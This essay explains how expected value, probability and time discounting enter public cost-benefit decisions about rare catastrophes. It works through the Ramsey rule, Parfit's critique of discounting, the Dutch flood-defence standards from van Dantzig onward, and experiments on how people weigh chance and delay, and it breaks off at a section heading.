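# Probability, time and expected value in public decisions about rare catastrophes

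## Expected value, probability and time discounting

Governments regularly spend money to prevent disasters that will probably not happen, such as a flood higher than any on record, a reactor accident, or a pandemic worse than the last one. Cost-benefit analysis is the standard method for deciding how much to spend. An analyst lists a policy's costs and benefits, expresses as many as possible in money, and compares the totals. Rare catastrophes complicate this in two ways. The harm may never occur, so the analyst has to weight it by its probability. It may also be decades or centuries away, in which case most analysts also weight it by how far in the future it is.

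Probabilities and discount factors are both weights, usually less than one, that make a future harm count for less today. A one-in-ten chance of losing $1 billion tomorrow has an expected cost of $100 million. A certain loss of $1 billion in 116 years, discounted at 2% a year, also comes to about $100 million. Because the calculations are so similar, analysts may treat a distant harm as if it were an improbable one. This is often harmless, but when a policy's sole purpose is to make a catastrophe less likely, it can erase the benefit they set out to measure.

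### The terms and the formula

Expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk* (Mintz-Woo 2019) illustrates it with a coin that pays £10 on heads and nothing on tails. The expected value is £5, which is the average payout over many tosses and a fair price for one toss, even though no single toss pays £5.

Expected utility is the same sum computed on welfare rather than on money or lives, so that an extra unit can count for less as the total grows. Someone with savings of £10,000 can sensibly refuse an even chance of winning £12,000 or losing £9,000. The bet gains £1,500 on average, but the loss would hurt more than the win would help. (At the far end of the scale the multiplication behaves strangely: a minute probability of a vast enough outcome can outweigh any sure good, and some distributions have an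 infinite expected loss.)

Time enters through the discount rate, the yearly rate at which an analyst marks down later benefits. The discount factor is the resulting weight on a benefit in a given year, 1/(1 + r)^t for a rate r and a year t. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), which supplements the British government's appraisal manual, the Green Book, tabulates these factors: at 3.5% a benefit ten years away gets a weight of 0.71, and a benefit thirty years away 0.36. None of this has to do with inflation, which analysts strip out before they start. Multiplying a future benefit or cost by its discount factor gives its present value, and for a programme that prevents harm the whole calculation fits on one line:

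present value = sum over years of (probability × harm avoided × discount factor)

The probability here is the amount by which the programme cuts the chance of the harm. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent study commissioned by HM Treasury, Freeman and Groom (2026) express the same calculation as the expected net benefit in year t divided by (1 + r)^t. They say the formula requires that a project twice the size has twice the value, that two projects together are worth the sum of their separate values, and that the analyst can list every possible outcome and give each a probability. The last condition is routine for a bypass but much harder to meet for a catastrophe nobody has seen.

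### A worked example

To include lives in an expected value calculation, economists give them a money figure called the value of a statistical life (VSL). It is the amount people pay for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of the cut. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the economist and minister Andrew Leigh, gives the example of a 1-in-1,000 risk, where the VSL is about a thousand times what people will pay to remove the risk. If a thousand people would each pay $10,000, the VSL is $10 million, because together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. The VSL is a measure of how much people value small reductions in risk, not the price of any particular person's life.

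Suppose a country faces a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of a catastrophe that would kill a million people, and a programme would halve that chance for 50 years. The programme would cut the annual probability by 1 in 20,000, avoiding 50 expected deaths a year. At a VSL of $10 million, the benefit is $500 million a year. The present value of these benefits depends on the discount rate.

| Discount rate | Benefit in year 10, valued today | Benefit in year 50, valued today | All 50 years |
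|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $500 million | $500 million | $25.0 billion |
| 2% | $410 million | $186 million | $15.7 billion |
| 7% | $254 million | $17 million | $6.9 billion |

A programme that costs $10 billion at the outset passes a cost-benefit test at a 2% discount rate and fails at 7%. Over this horizon, though, the probability matters more than the discount rate. If the true yearly chance is 1 in 100,000, the benefit at 2% drops to about $1.6 billion and the programme fails at either rate. Moving from 2% to 7% divides the benefit by a little over two, whereas a tenfold lower probability divides it by ten, and tenfold errors are easy to make about events that have never happened. Over longer horizons the discount rate matters more. For a benefit 200 years away, moving from 2% to 7% divides the present value by about 14,000.

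The programme will almost certainly not deliver the $15.7 billion, because the chance that it prevents a catastrophe at any time in its 50 years is about 1 in 400. In the other 399 cases the country pays for the programme and saves nobody. A government that runs hundreds of unrelated programmes of this sort can expect a result close to the average across all of them, which is a good practical reason to go by expected value. A government making a single large bet needs a further argument for doing so.

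Nobody designed the value of a statistical life (VSL) for this use. Economists estimate it from what individuals pay to avoid small risks to themselves. Multiplying it by a million assumes that a million deaths in one event are exactly as bad as a million deaths spread across a country and a century, and ignores the additional harm from collapsed hospitals or a government that can no longer function.

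### The Ramsey rule

*Choosing the Future* (Millner and Heal, 2021) describes two main ways to arrive at a discount rate. One starts from market prices, and the other from the ethics of how to treat people who live at different times. The ethical approach usually uses the Ramsey rule, named after the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey, who published the underlying theory in 1928.

The idea is to ask how much welfare an extra pound of consumption would add in a later year, compared with a pound now. It might count for less because the analyst marks down later welfare only because it is later, at a yearly rate δ. This is pure time preference. It might also count for less because people will be richer by then and will get less out of an extra pound. How much less depends on the growth rate of consumption, g, and on how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer, η. If consumption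 grows to e^(gt) times its present level, an extra pound adds that figure to the power −η as much welfare, and the two reductions multiply:

e^(−δt) × (e^(gt))^(−η) = e^(−(δ + ηg)t), so r = δ + ηg

If consumption grows by 2% a year and η is 1, consumption doubles in about 35 years, and an extra pound then adds half as much welfare. The growth term is therefore 2%. HM Treasury uses these values for growth and η, and sets pure time preference at 0.5%.

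Only δ discounts for time itself. The growth term depends on a forecast of how rich future people will be, which can be wrong. Mintz-Woo points out that the formula relies on strong assumptions, including a constant η and generations of identical size. If a catastrophe makes the future poorer, g is negative, and an extra pound then is worth more than a pound now. Freeman and Groom address this by splitting the discount rate in two. They propose one risk-free rate for all projects of the same length, plus a risk premium that depends on whether a project's benefits come mainly in good times or bad. Under their formula, a project whose benefits come when people are worst off gets a negative premium and so a lower discount rate. This should apply to many protections against disaster.

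The growth term is also harder to apply to lives. An extra year of life does not lose value as incomes rise, so HM Treasury drops the wealth effect when it discounts effects on health. Freeman and Groom explain that British analysts discount the years of healthy life first and then convert them into money at today's price. The worked example oversimplifies by holding the VSL at $10 million for 50 years while discounting at a rate that assumes growing wealth, which implies that people will become much richer but pay no more for their own safety. If the VSL rose with incomes, all the present values in the table would be higher.

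### When a hazard behaves like a discount rate

HM Treasury's standard discount rate is 3.5%, of which time preference and growth account for 2.5%. The other 1% is an allowance for "catastrophic risk", meaning disruptions such as natural disasters that have no direct connection with the project, together with a small premium for systemic risk. The official British discount rate therefore includes a probability as well as time preference and growth.

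A hazard rate is the probability per year that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. If a society faces a constant hazard of 1% a year, its chance of surviving a century is 0.99^100, or 0.366. If it faces no hazard and an analyst discounts at 1% a year, the weight on a benefit in a hundred years is 1/1.01^100, or 0.370. Either way, the benefit keeps a weight of about 0.37. Mintz-Woo notes that economists have known of this equivalence since at least a 1965 paper by Menahem Yaari. It is exact in continuous time, because the hazard rate h is added to the rate of pure time preference δ, giving a benefit at time t a weight of e^(−(δ + h)t).

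When may an analyst take the shortcut? Mintz-Woo gives two conditions. The event has to come from outside the model, so that its probability is the same whatever policy the government picks, and once it has happened the outcome has to have the same value under every policy. Human extinction from an unrelated cause usually qualifies when the choice is between two climate policies. Let q be the chance that extinction comes first, A and B the values of the two policies if it does not, and X the value of the world if it does. The difference between the policies is

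[(1 − q)A + qX] − [(1 − q)B + qX] = (1 − q)(A − B)

X, the value of extinction, cancels out, so the analyst can scale down later benefits by the chance that people survive to enjoy them, without saying how bad extinction would be. Mintz-Woo considers this the main attraction of the method, because philosophers disagree about whether extinction has a value of zero, some other value, or none that anyone can compare with ordinary outcomes.

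The cancellation fails when the policy changes the hazard. Suppose two policies differ only in the chance of extinction, which is q₁ without the programme and q₂ with it, and let V be the value of the future if humanity survives. The difference in expected value is now (q₁ − q₂)(V − X). The programme's benefit is the reduction in the probability of extinction multiplied by the value extinction would destroy, rather than a separate benefit scaled by that probability. Because X no longer cancels, the analyst has to put a value on the catastrophe. An analyst who instead added the 1-in-10,000 hazard of the worked example to the discount rate would raise the rate by a hundredth of a percentage point, but would have no stream of benefits to discount and so would value the programme at zero.

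The conditions exclude even some events whose probability does not depend on policy. Mintz-Woo's example is a plague unrelated to the climate. Its probability is the same under every climate policy, but climate policy may affect how many people are alive when it strikes, so it does not belong in the rate. He grants that no real-world event meets the conditions perfectly, and they apply to models, which leave out some details.

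Hazards also differ between projects. A vaccine stockpile may expire or fail to match the virus that appears, while a sea wall and a nuclear waste store each face other dangers. A common allowance of 1% a year will therefore be too high for some projects and too low for others. Freeman and Groom advise HM Treasury not to "overwork the discount rate". They say analysts should include anything specific to a project in the estimate of its benefits and use the rate only for time and the risk premium.

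Hazards also change over time and are uncertain. Suppose the yearly hazard is either zero or 2%, with equal probability. The average is 1%, but the chance of surviving a century is about 0.57, compared with 0.37 under a constant 1% hazard. The chance of surviving three centuries is still just over 0.5, whereas discounting at a constant 1% would give that date a weight of 0.05. Most of the worlds that survive that long are ones where the hazard was zero.

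Some events become more likely over longer periods. An event with a 1-in-10,000 chance each year has a negligible chance of happening next year, but about a 63% chance of happening at least once in 10,000 years. The economist Kenneth Arrow observed that rules for nuclear waste already cover such periods. Regulators who require a very small probability of rupture over the next 10,000 years are in effect not discounting, because even a modest discount rate would give almost no weight to deaths more than a few hundred years away.

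### Parfit's argument against discounting for time

In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) concluded that analysts should account for uncertainty directly and never by discounting for time. His example is radiation that escapes from a nuclear plant. People often defend discounting because remote effects are less likely to occur. Parfit replies that this confuses whether predictions about the further future are less likely to be correct with whether we may give a correct prediction less weight because of its date. The answer to the first question is often yes, but that does not support a yes to the second.

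At a discount rate of 5%, he writes, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 400 years, a conclusion he calls outrageous. (The ratio after 400 years is actually about 300 million, and it takes about 425 years to reach a billion, but this doesn't affect his objection.) He then describes an optimist who expects someone to invent a cure or countermeasure within four centuries, and who therefore thinks radiation deaths at that date are a billion times less likely. If that estimate is sound, the optimist also has good reason to ignore those deaths. But the optimist's claim is about medicine and can be checked and revised. It doesn't imply that a person who dies of radiation in 400 years matters a billionth as much as one who dies next year.

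Parfit accepts the optimist's procedure of discounting for improbability, which he calls a "probabilistic discount rate". He objects to using a temporal rate in its place because it leads people to claim that remote harms are less important when they mean less likely. His stronger objection is that the two rates can differ. Predictions do not become less reliable by a steady n percent a year, and some are more likely to be true of the further future than of the near future.

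Parfit tests other defences of discounting in the same way. One is that money invested now will grow, so a small sum set aside today could compensate someone whom a policy injures in twenty years. This is a reason to worry less about the later injury only if somebody will actually pay the compensation. If nobody will, because the victims will be impossible to identify, the reason no longer applies, but the analysis still discounts the injury. Another defence is that without discounting the present generation would owe unlimited sacrifices to the future. Parfit replies by comparing a minor catastrophe soon with a major one later, where preventing either would cost the same. Preventing the major one requires no extra sacrifice, yet an analyst who applies a discount rate may conclude that it is less worth preventing. He concludes that these arguments support the rate at most as a crude rule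 of thumb. Distance in space also correlates with things that matter morally, but no one proposes discounting harm by a fixed percentage per yard.

In 1992 Parfit and the economist Tyler Cowen restated the argument that it is a mistake to discount for time "rather than" for probability. Mintz-Woo calls this a false choice because the probability of an outside hazard can itself produce a positive discount rate. He adds that an analyst who gives a future cost a smaller present value need not think the cost will matter less when it arrives. Mintz-Woo and Parfit are closer than the exchange suggests, as both want any discount to rest on probabilities and neither defends discounting welfare solely because of when it occurs.

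There are serious practical reasons to discount all projects at the same rate. The philosopher John Broome would have analysts list the scenarios, weight each by its probability, and add up the results. Mintz-Woo agrees that this would be ideal and more transparent, but no analyst can list and value everything that might interrupt a project. Using common rates also lets a finance ministry compare a hospital with a railway on equal terms, and gives departments less room to adjust the rate until a scheme they favour passes. This seems right for hospitals and railways, because the chance that an unrelated disaster cuts the benefits short is small, about the same for both, and not something either project can change. Programmes against catastrophe don't meet those conditions, so analysts have to write out the probabilities for them despite the extra work.

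The other reply is that people care less about later welfare, and that a democratic government should act on what its citizens care about. *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, an earlier version of Parfit's argument, quotes a writer who wanted government decisions to "reflect only the preferences of present individuals". Parfit answers that whether a government should override a majority is a separate question from whether the majority is right. That is fair, but it doesn't help an official decide what she may do on behalf of voters who disagree with him. His better point is that impatience with one's own future is arguably one's own business, but most public policies also affect children and people not yet born, who have no vote.

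Mogensen, in *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, reports broad agreement among moral philosophers that pure time preference should be zero, but suggests that they may have neglected agent-relative reasons, which depend on one's relationship to the people affected. Parents may favour their own children over strangers, and perhaps a generation may likewise favour its near descendants over remote ones. Parfit had raised two objections to this idea. First, the weight we give to people's interests should level off above zero as kinship weakens, since we owe something even to strangers, whereas a constant discount rate shrinks that weight towards nothing. Second, special ties do not seem to license grave harms. A government that expected its nuclear tests to cause deaths from fallout could not excuse them by moving the tests to where foreigners live. Mogensen argues that these objections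 fail. Even so, the analogy with parents and children is weakest for grave harms and long horizons, and a programme against catastrophe deals with both.

### Risk aversion, probability weighting and deep uncertainty

A decision-maker can depart from expected value without discounting for time. Risk aversion changes how outcomes are valued. A risk-averse authority would prefer the programme in the worked example to one that saves exactly 50 people every year, because it considers the millionth death in a single disaster worse than the first. Probability weighting instead gives an outcome a decision weight that differs from its probability, as when a person reacts to a 1-in-20,000 chance as if it were 1 in 2,000. The VSL may already reflect some of this, because economists infer it from what people pay to avoid small risks. Under deep uncertainty (also called Knightian uncertainty), no well-founded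 probability can be given, so outcomes cannot be weighted by probability.

Freeman and Groom suggest extreme climate change, pandemics with very high morbidity, catastrophic disruption from AI, and nuclear war as possible examples of deep uncertainty, against which they call discounting "toothless". An alternative is to minimise regret by choosing the policy whose worst shortfall against the best choice in hindsight is smallest, though they warn that such methods are complex and largely untested in practice. They also think that people claim Knightian uncertainty too readily, when estimating a probability is hard but not impossible, and that HM Treasury should accept the claim only rarely. In a lecture for the Australian Treasury, Leigh also accepts that the probabilities may be missing, but still wants to keep cost-benefit analysis as a disciplined way to reckon with the size of the loss.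 In the worked example, if experts cannot choose between a yearly chance of 1 in a million and one of 1 in 10,000, the programme is worth between $157 million and $15.7 billion at the same 2% discount rate.

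## Dutch flood defences

Dutch governments have used cost-benefit analysis to plan water works for more than a century, according to the Netherlands Bureau for Economic Policy Analysis (CPB, 2017). More than half of the country is prone to flooding, so governments repeatedly face the same kind of decision, and tide gauges record how often the sea comes near the top of the dikes. Analysts can therefore estimate most of the terms in the expected value formula, which is rarely possible for catastrophes.

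### The question after 1953

On 1 February 1953 a storm raised the sea in the southwest of the Netherlands far above any previously known level. The water broke the dikes in 67 places, flooded more than 150,000 hectares, killed over 1,800 people and caused damage equal to about a tenth of gross domestic product. The government set up the Delta Commission, a committee of hydraulic engineers, to prevent a repetition. The commission advised closing four of the six sea inlets. The other two had to stay open so that ships could reach Rotterdam and Antwerp, and the commission had to decide how much to raise the dikes along them.

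Engineers had traditionally built dikes to withstand the highest flood recorded at the site. In 1939 the engineer P. J. Wemelsfelder showed why this did not guarantee safety. He plotted how often high tides at Hook of Holland had exceeded each level between 1888 and 1937, and on logarithmic paper the points lay close to a straight line. Each equal increase in height divided the yearly chance of a higher tide by about the same factor, and nothing in the data suggested a maximum. No dike could be completely safe, so the commission needed a way to choose how much risk to accept.

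In October 1953 the director of the Delft Hydraulic Laboratory took the problem to the Mathematical Centre in Amsterdam, which had a provisional solution by December. The mathematician David van Dantzig set out the full method in *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention* (1956).

### Van Dantzig's answer

Let P0 be the yearly chance that the sea rises above the present dike. If engineers raise the dike by x metres, the chance falls to P0·exp(−αx), where α measures how quickly extreme water levels become rarer with height. At α = 3 per metre, every 23 cm of added height halves the chance, and every 77 cm divides it by ten.

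Van Dantzig assumed that a flood destroys everything of value behind the dike, causing a loss V that includes buildings, cattle, industry and interrupted production. The expected loss each year is then P0·exp(−αx)·V. In the simplest version this stays the same forever, so its present value is the expected yearly loss divided by the discount rate δ. (Van Dantzig's δ is the whole discount rate, written r in the Ramsey rule above, not pure time preference.) He pictured this present value as an insurance fund just large enough for the interest to cover the expected losses each year.

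Raising the dike costs a fixed sum plus k for each metre. The fixed sum does not affect the best height once the government has decided to build, which leaves this to minimise:

kx + P0·exp(−αx)·V/δ

Each extra metre costs the same, but removes less expected loss than the one before. Building should stop where the next bit of height costs exactly what it saves:

k = α·P0·exp(−αx)·V/δ

Rearranging gives the yearly flood probability that remains at the best height, and then the height itself:

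P0·exp(−αx) = δk/(αV)

x = (1/α)·ln(αP0V/(δk))

Suppose raising the dikes by a metre costs €40 million, α is 3 per metre and a flood would cost €10 billion. At a discount rate of 4%, the best flood probability is 0.04 × 40 million / (3 × 10 billion), or 1 in 18,750 a year. At 2%, it is 1 in 37,500. The table also gives the heights, calculated from a starting flood probability of 0.0038 a year, van Dantzig's high estimate for the existing dikes.

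| Discount rate | Yearly flood chance before | Height added | Cost of the added height | Yearly flood chance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1 in 263 | 1.42 m | €57 million | 1 in 18,750 |
| 2% | 1 in 263 | 1.65 m | €66 million | 1 in 37,500 |
| 4% | 1 in 132 | 1.65 m | €66 million | 1 in 18,750 |

The height depends on P0 and δ only through their ratio, so halving the discount rate or doubling the flood probability adds the same 23 cm to the dike. If the flood probability has doubled, the extra height only offsets the added danger to residents, whereas if the discount rate has been halved, it halves their chance of being flooded. An official who confuses the two changes may still order the right dike, but will misinform residents about their risk.

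Van Dantzig was unsure of the constants in his calculation. The land was sinking and the sea rising by perhaps 0.7 m a century, wealth was growing at an unknown rate, and he found no market interest rate suited to a project that would last for centuries. He also found it hard to see why the safety of later generations should depend so heavily on the interest rate in one particular year. He therefore used the most unfavourable values he thought realistic. Together, these gave a dike that could withstand 6.73 m of water at Hook of Holland, compared with 4.25 m at the time. He thought this too pessimistic and settled on about 6 m.

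He found it harder to account for human lives. Because the dike's height depends on the logarithm of the estimated loss, V, adding 3% to V raises the dike by only 1 cm, and he thought any ordinary allowance for lives would have a similarly small effect. Doubling V would add 23 cm but, by the 1953 figures, would value each death at about a million guilders. (He wrote 100,000, which does not fit his figures for losses and deaths.) He concluded that the responsible authorities should choose how much to multiply V to account for lives, because mathematics, statistics and economics could not determine it.

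The Delta Commission calculated a best flood probability of 1 in 125,000 a year for Central Holland, the area that includes Amsterdam, Rotterdam and The Hague. According to the Expertise Network for Flood Protection's *Fundamentals of Flood Protection* (2016), the commission turned this into a rule that the dikes must safely withstand a water level with a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000. A dike that safely withstands its design level will usually survive somewhat higher water too, so the gap between the two figures is smaller than it appears. *Economically efficient flood protection standards for the Netherlands* (Kind, 2014) notes that Central Holland was the only area for which the commission compared costs with benefits. It set the other coastal standards by comparing potential damage with Central Holland's and ignored what the dikes would cost. For the upper rivers, a later committee considered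 nothing stricter than 1 in 1,250 a year, because it disliked what dike works had done to the landscape.

### Raising a dike more than once

Van Dantzig allowed for growth and sinking land, but he assumed that each round of work would restore the same flood probability. The economist Carel Eijgenraam, in *Optimal safety standards for dike-ring areas*, called this solution "both incomplete and wrong". If the property behind a dike doubles in value, an unchanged flood probability means twice the expected loss. Eijgenraam explained in *From optimal to practical safety standards for dike-ring areas* that, under some conditions, the best policy is to keep the expected yearly loss within a constant range. The flood probability then has to fall as the country grows richer.

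His model also covers when to build. Moving machinery and rebuilding roads costs much the same whether a dike is raised a little or a lot, so it pays to raise it by a lot and then leave it for decades. The flood probability rises gradually with the water level between heightenings and drops sharply at each one. The government does best to wait until the work would cut expected damage in its first year by as much as a year's interest on its cost.

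Eijgenraam, Kind, Bak and colleagues (2014), in *Economically Efficient Standards to Protect the Netherlands Against Flooding*, applied this to all 53 large areas inside rings of dikes, looking at least 300 years ahead. Their efficient standard for a given year is still roughly van Dantzig's δk/(αV), where k is now the average cost per unit of height and V is the damage a flood would do in that year. If the sea rises faster, engineers have to raise the dikes again sooner and the cost is much greater, but the efficient standard hardly changes. For Voorne-Putten, southwest of Rotterdam, the team recommended tightening the standard from 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 10,000. The model's best plan was to build to about 1 in 20,000 and let the flood probability rise until the next round of work.

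In 2008 a second Delta Committee recommended making every standard at least ten times stricter, because the economy had grown fivefold since 1953 and the population had nearly doubled. It did not base this on a cost-benefit analysis. The team estimated that the committee's plan would cost €11.5 billion, and that tightening the standards only where the benefits exceeded the costs, along parts of the Rhine and Meuse, in southern Flevoland and near Rotterdam, would cost €3.7 billion. The government accepted the more limited plan in 2012, and the committee's chairman later agreed.

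The €7.8 billion difference is the team's own estimate of the saving relative to a proposal, not to existing spending. The rates of return are better evidence that the money would have been poorly spent. The recommended works would each return at least 5.5% of their cost in the first year through lower expected damage, compared with an average of 1% for the rest. The team also estimated undiscounted benefits of about €10 billion over 33 years. Discounted at 5.5%, these are worth about €4.2 billion, not far above the cost, although the dikes would continue to prevent damage after the 33 years.

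### The limit on each person's risk

New standards took effect on 1 January 2017. They set a maximum yearly probability of flooding for each of 234 stretches of dike, dam and dune. Dutch Water Sector reported that these limits range from 1 in 300 to 1 in 1,000,000. The old standards specified a water level that the defences had to withstand, and the new ones also take into account the chance that a weak dike gives way at a lower level.

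For each stretch the government calculated the flood probability with the best balance of costs and benefits, counting each death at €6.7 million. It also applied a limit that takes no account of cost. Nobody living behind the dikes may face a yearly risk of more than 1 in 100,000 of dying in a flood, where

individual risk = flood probability × chance of dying in a flood × (1 − share of people evacuated in time)

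A flood in a small, deep polder that fills quickly might kill about one person in ten. If nobody can leave beforehand, the limit allows a flood probability of at most 1 in 10,000. In a larger deep polder, where about one in a hundred might die, it allows 1 in 1,000. The standard is set by whichever calculation gives the smaller flood probability. The Expertise Network for Flood Protection reports that this is the individual limit for about a third of the stretches. The government set stricter standards for six stretches in the southwest because a single breach there could kill so many people.

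The government added the limit because expected value adds up losses across a whole area and does not measure how the risk falls on particular people. In a small, deep polder, for example, raising the dike might cost €10 million a metre and a flood might do €200 million of damage, counting deaths. At a 4% discount rate, the best flood probability by expected value is 1 in 1,500 a year. If nobody is evacuated and a flood kills one in ten residents, each resident's yearly risk of death is 1 in 15,000, almost seven times the limit. Meeting the limit takes another 63 cm of dike, which costs €6.3 million and prevents expected losses worth €2.8 million. The extra height is not worthwhile by expected value because few people live there and their property is worth little. TU Delft's engineering textbook *Safety Standards* says such limits are meant to avoid disproportionate exposure. The old policy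 did not guarantee everyone the same basic protection, according to the Delta Programme's *What are the consequences of the new policy relating to flood risk*.

Eijgenraam and colleagues were wary of basing the standards mainly on risks to life. They described the choice as a massive trade-off between efficiency and equity, and argued that cost-benefit standards were more robust and the only transparent way to link society's benefits to its costs. The €6.3 million could probably save more lives elsewhere. But the limit overrides the cost-benefit result only where that result would leave someone badly exposed, and the added cost is low because making a dike ten times safer means raising it by about 77 cm, whoever lives behind it. The government has until 2050 to bring everyone within the limit.

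### A lower discount rate

The analysis behind the 2017 standards used a discount rate of 5.5% a year. Since 1 January 2026 the standard Dutch rate has been 2.8% for costs and benefits up to 35 years away and 1.8% for later ones (Ministerie van Financiën, *Waardering van risico's bij publieke investeringsprojecten*, 2025). The near-term rate is higher than under the previous rules, set in 2020, and the long-term rate is lower. A benefit 56 years away now gets a weight of 0.26, compared with 0.05 at 5.5%. Lower rates, 2.2% and then 1.4%, apply to largely unavoidable fixed costs, a category that seems to cover most spending on dikes.

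In the worked example, lowering the discount rate from 5.5% to 2.8% would lower the best flood probability from about 1 in 13,600 to 1 in 26,800. The legal standards do not change automatically with the rate, but the law requires an evaluation every twelve years, which could change them.

The Werkgroep discontovoet (2025), the independent committee that recommended the new rates, set the risk-free part at zero, so the whole rate is a risk premium. It chose a lower rate after 35 years mainly because investors in property, which makes up over half of Dutch household wealth, require a smaller return over long periods. Freeman and Groom argue for a lower premium on projects that pay off in bad times, which might justify a rate near zero or below for flood defences. But the damage a dike prevents grows with the economy, which supports a positive premium, and one flooded polder would not make the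 whole country poor. The Dutch rules still apply the standard rate to the benefits.

### Why the method suited floods

Engineers estimate the frequency of rare storms by extrapolating from ordinary ones, so even harmless storms add useful data every year. Losses are also limited, since a polder contains a finite amount of property and a finite number of people, and the rest of the country can pay to rebuild it. Van Dantzig knew that the country might be unable to do so after a large enough flood. He sketched a curve of losses against the area flooded, with a sharp jump where the country could no longer afford to reclaim the land, and a final level at which national existence would become impossible. He could not say where the jump lay, and his formula leaves it out.

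Dutch governments also make these decisions repeatedly, for many stretches of dike over many decades, and can spread the losses from any one flood across all taxpayers. These are the practical reasons given earlier for using expected value. Van Dantzig nevertheless doubted that there were enough comparable risks to justify it. The same storm can strike many dikes in one night, as in 1953, so the risks to the 53 protected areas are not independent. Repetition helps more reliably by letting engineers correct mistakes. After very high river levels in 1993 and 1995, they concluded that extreme flows were more common than they had thought, and the government began new works.

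### From a century of tides to a 1-in-10,000 flood

The weakest part of the calculation is extrapolating from about a hundred years of measurements to a flood with a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000. Van Dantzig's line for Hook of Holland puts the 1-in-100 level at 3.53 m and the 1-in-10,000 level at 5.03 m. Records provide some evidence for the lower level, but the additional 1.5 m depends on the line staying straight, and van Dantzig admitted that there were no grounds to assume it would in the long run. Friction might make the very highest levels rarer than the line predicts. But the highest floods on record tended to be higher than it predicted, which suggested that a different type of storm had caused them.

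His colleagues tested this by analysing only storms that had followed similar paths. The extra height needed to halve the yearly chance of flooding rose from 21 cm to 25 cm. Builders who relied on the smaller figure would put their dike 1.40 m above the 1-in-100 level, expecting a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000. If the larger figure was right, the chance would be about 1 in 4,800. They would be unlikely to discover such an error quickly from experience. The chance of a century with no flood that high is 99% if the yearly probability is 1 in 10,000, and still 90% if it is 1 in 1,000.

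The Dutch authorities now include this kind of ignorance in the flood probability. An engineer who found the two storm estimates equally believable would average the resulting probabilities, get about 1 in 6,500, and build higher to compensate. The standard partly avoids this problem because its formula, δk/(αV), does not include P0, though engineers still need P0 to know whether a dike meets the standard. Eijgenraam and colleagues ran 10,000 random combinations of their uncertain cost and damage figures, and the upper end of the 80% range for the efficient standard was on average five times the lower end. Most of that spread came from uncertainty about flood damage.

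In the worked example at 4%, engineers who overestimate the sea's danger tenfold waste about €19 million on unnecessary height, net of the flood losses it prevents. If they underestimate it tenfold, they save €31 million on construction but add €120 million in expected losses, for a net cost of €89 million. Underestimating is the costlier mistake, which supports van Dantzig's choice of pessimistic values. Both mistakes are affordable for a dike that protects €10 billion of property, but the second is affordable only because V has a limit, since the extra expected loss grows in proportion to the value of what lies behind the dike.

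## Experiments on how people weigh chance and delay

When people make choices for themselves, they rarely weigh losses the way the Dutch dike formula does. Psychologists and economists have measured how people weigh improbable and delayed outcomes, mostly by offering students small sums of money. These experiments help show whether people treat a delayed payment like an uncertain one. They have also led to a debate about whether governments should use the public's weights instead of the probabilities.

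### The probability-weighting function

Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, asked 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford to compare bets with sure amounts of money. A computer showed each bet beside seven sure sums, then narrowed the range to find the sum the student considered as good as the bet. The students worked through 56 bets over three one-hour sessions, and each received $25 regardless of their choices.

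The typical student valued a 5% chance of winning $100 at $14, nearly three times its expected value, but valued a 95% chance of winning $100 at only $78. To describe this pattern, Tversky and Kahneman replaced each probability p with a decision weight:

w(p) = p^c / (p^c + (1 − p)^c)^(1/c)

If c is 1, the weight equals the probability. The smaller c is, the more the function raises low probabilities and lowers high ones. The median estimates were 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. At 0.69, a 1% chance of a loss gets a weight of about 4%, a 10% chance gets 17%, a 50% chance gets 45%, and a 99% chance gets 95%. The curve is steepest at the two ends, so going from no risk to a 1% risk matters much more to people than going from 50% to 51%.

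Higher stakes do not seem to remove the effect. Tversky and Kahneman cite an experiment in Beijing by Kachelmeier and Shehata, in which students could earn about three times their normal monthly income in one session. Even at the highest stakes, they priced a 5% chance of a prize at three times its expected value on average. (They were naming selling prices, which tend to be high.)

The weighting function is much less reliable for the very small probabilities that matter in catastrophes. Tversky and Kahneman claimed a reasonably good fit only between 5% and 95%, and warned that people may greatly overweight very small probabilities or ignore them. Their data are erratic at the low end. The typical student would pay $3 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $200, but $14 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $400.

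### Payments that are both risky and delayed

Many people prefer a sure $30 to an 80% chance of $40, but prefer a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30. The second choice only divides both probabilities by four, which should not change people's preference under expected utility theory. Economists call this extra preference for sure things the certainty effect. Delay produces a similar reversal, known as present bias. People take a smaller sum today over a larger one next month, but choose the larger sum if both are delayed by another six months.

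Keren and Roelofsma (1995) tested whether the two reversals are related. They gave six groups a hypothetical choice between 100 Dutch guilders and 110 guilders four weeks later. Three groups could have the smaller sum immediately, and three had to wait 26 weeks for it. Within each set of three, the chance of receiving the chosen payment was 100% for one group, 90% for another and 50% for the third.

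| Chance of payment | Chose 100 now over 110 in 4 weeks | Chose 100 in 26 weeks over 110 in 30 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 82% | 37% |
| 90% | 54% | 25% |
| 50% | 39% | 33% |

When payment was certain, the share of people who took the smaller sum was 45 percentage points higher if they could have it immediately than if they had to wait for it. When each payment had a 50% chance of being made, the difference was 6 points. A simple desire for immediate money would not explain this drop, because both options became equally risky. One explanation is that people see any future payment as slightly uncertain, so an immediate payment appeals to them because it is certain, and it loses that advantage when it has only a 50% chance.

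Weber and Chapman (2005) replicated Keren and Roelofsma's result but described the interaction between risk and delay as "complex and not easily understood". Öncüler (2000) also found that adding risk affected immediate choices more than future ones. But her participants discounted risky payments more heavily than certain ones, whereas Keren and Roelofsma's became more patient when payments were risky.

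In experiments that added delay to risky choices, Baucells and Heukamp (2010) found that delay can have much the same effect as dividing both options' probabilities by a common factor. Somasundaram and Eli (2022), in *Risk and time preferences interaction*, found that people hardly respond to delay when the chance of a gain is small, and respond more as the chance rises. A standard present-value calculation instead applies the same discount factor at every probability.

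### Certain and risky dates

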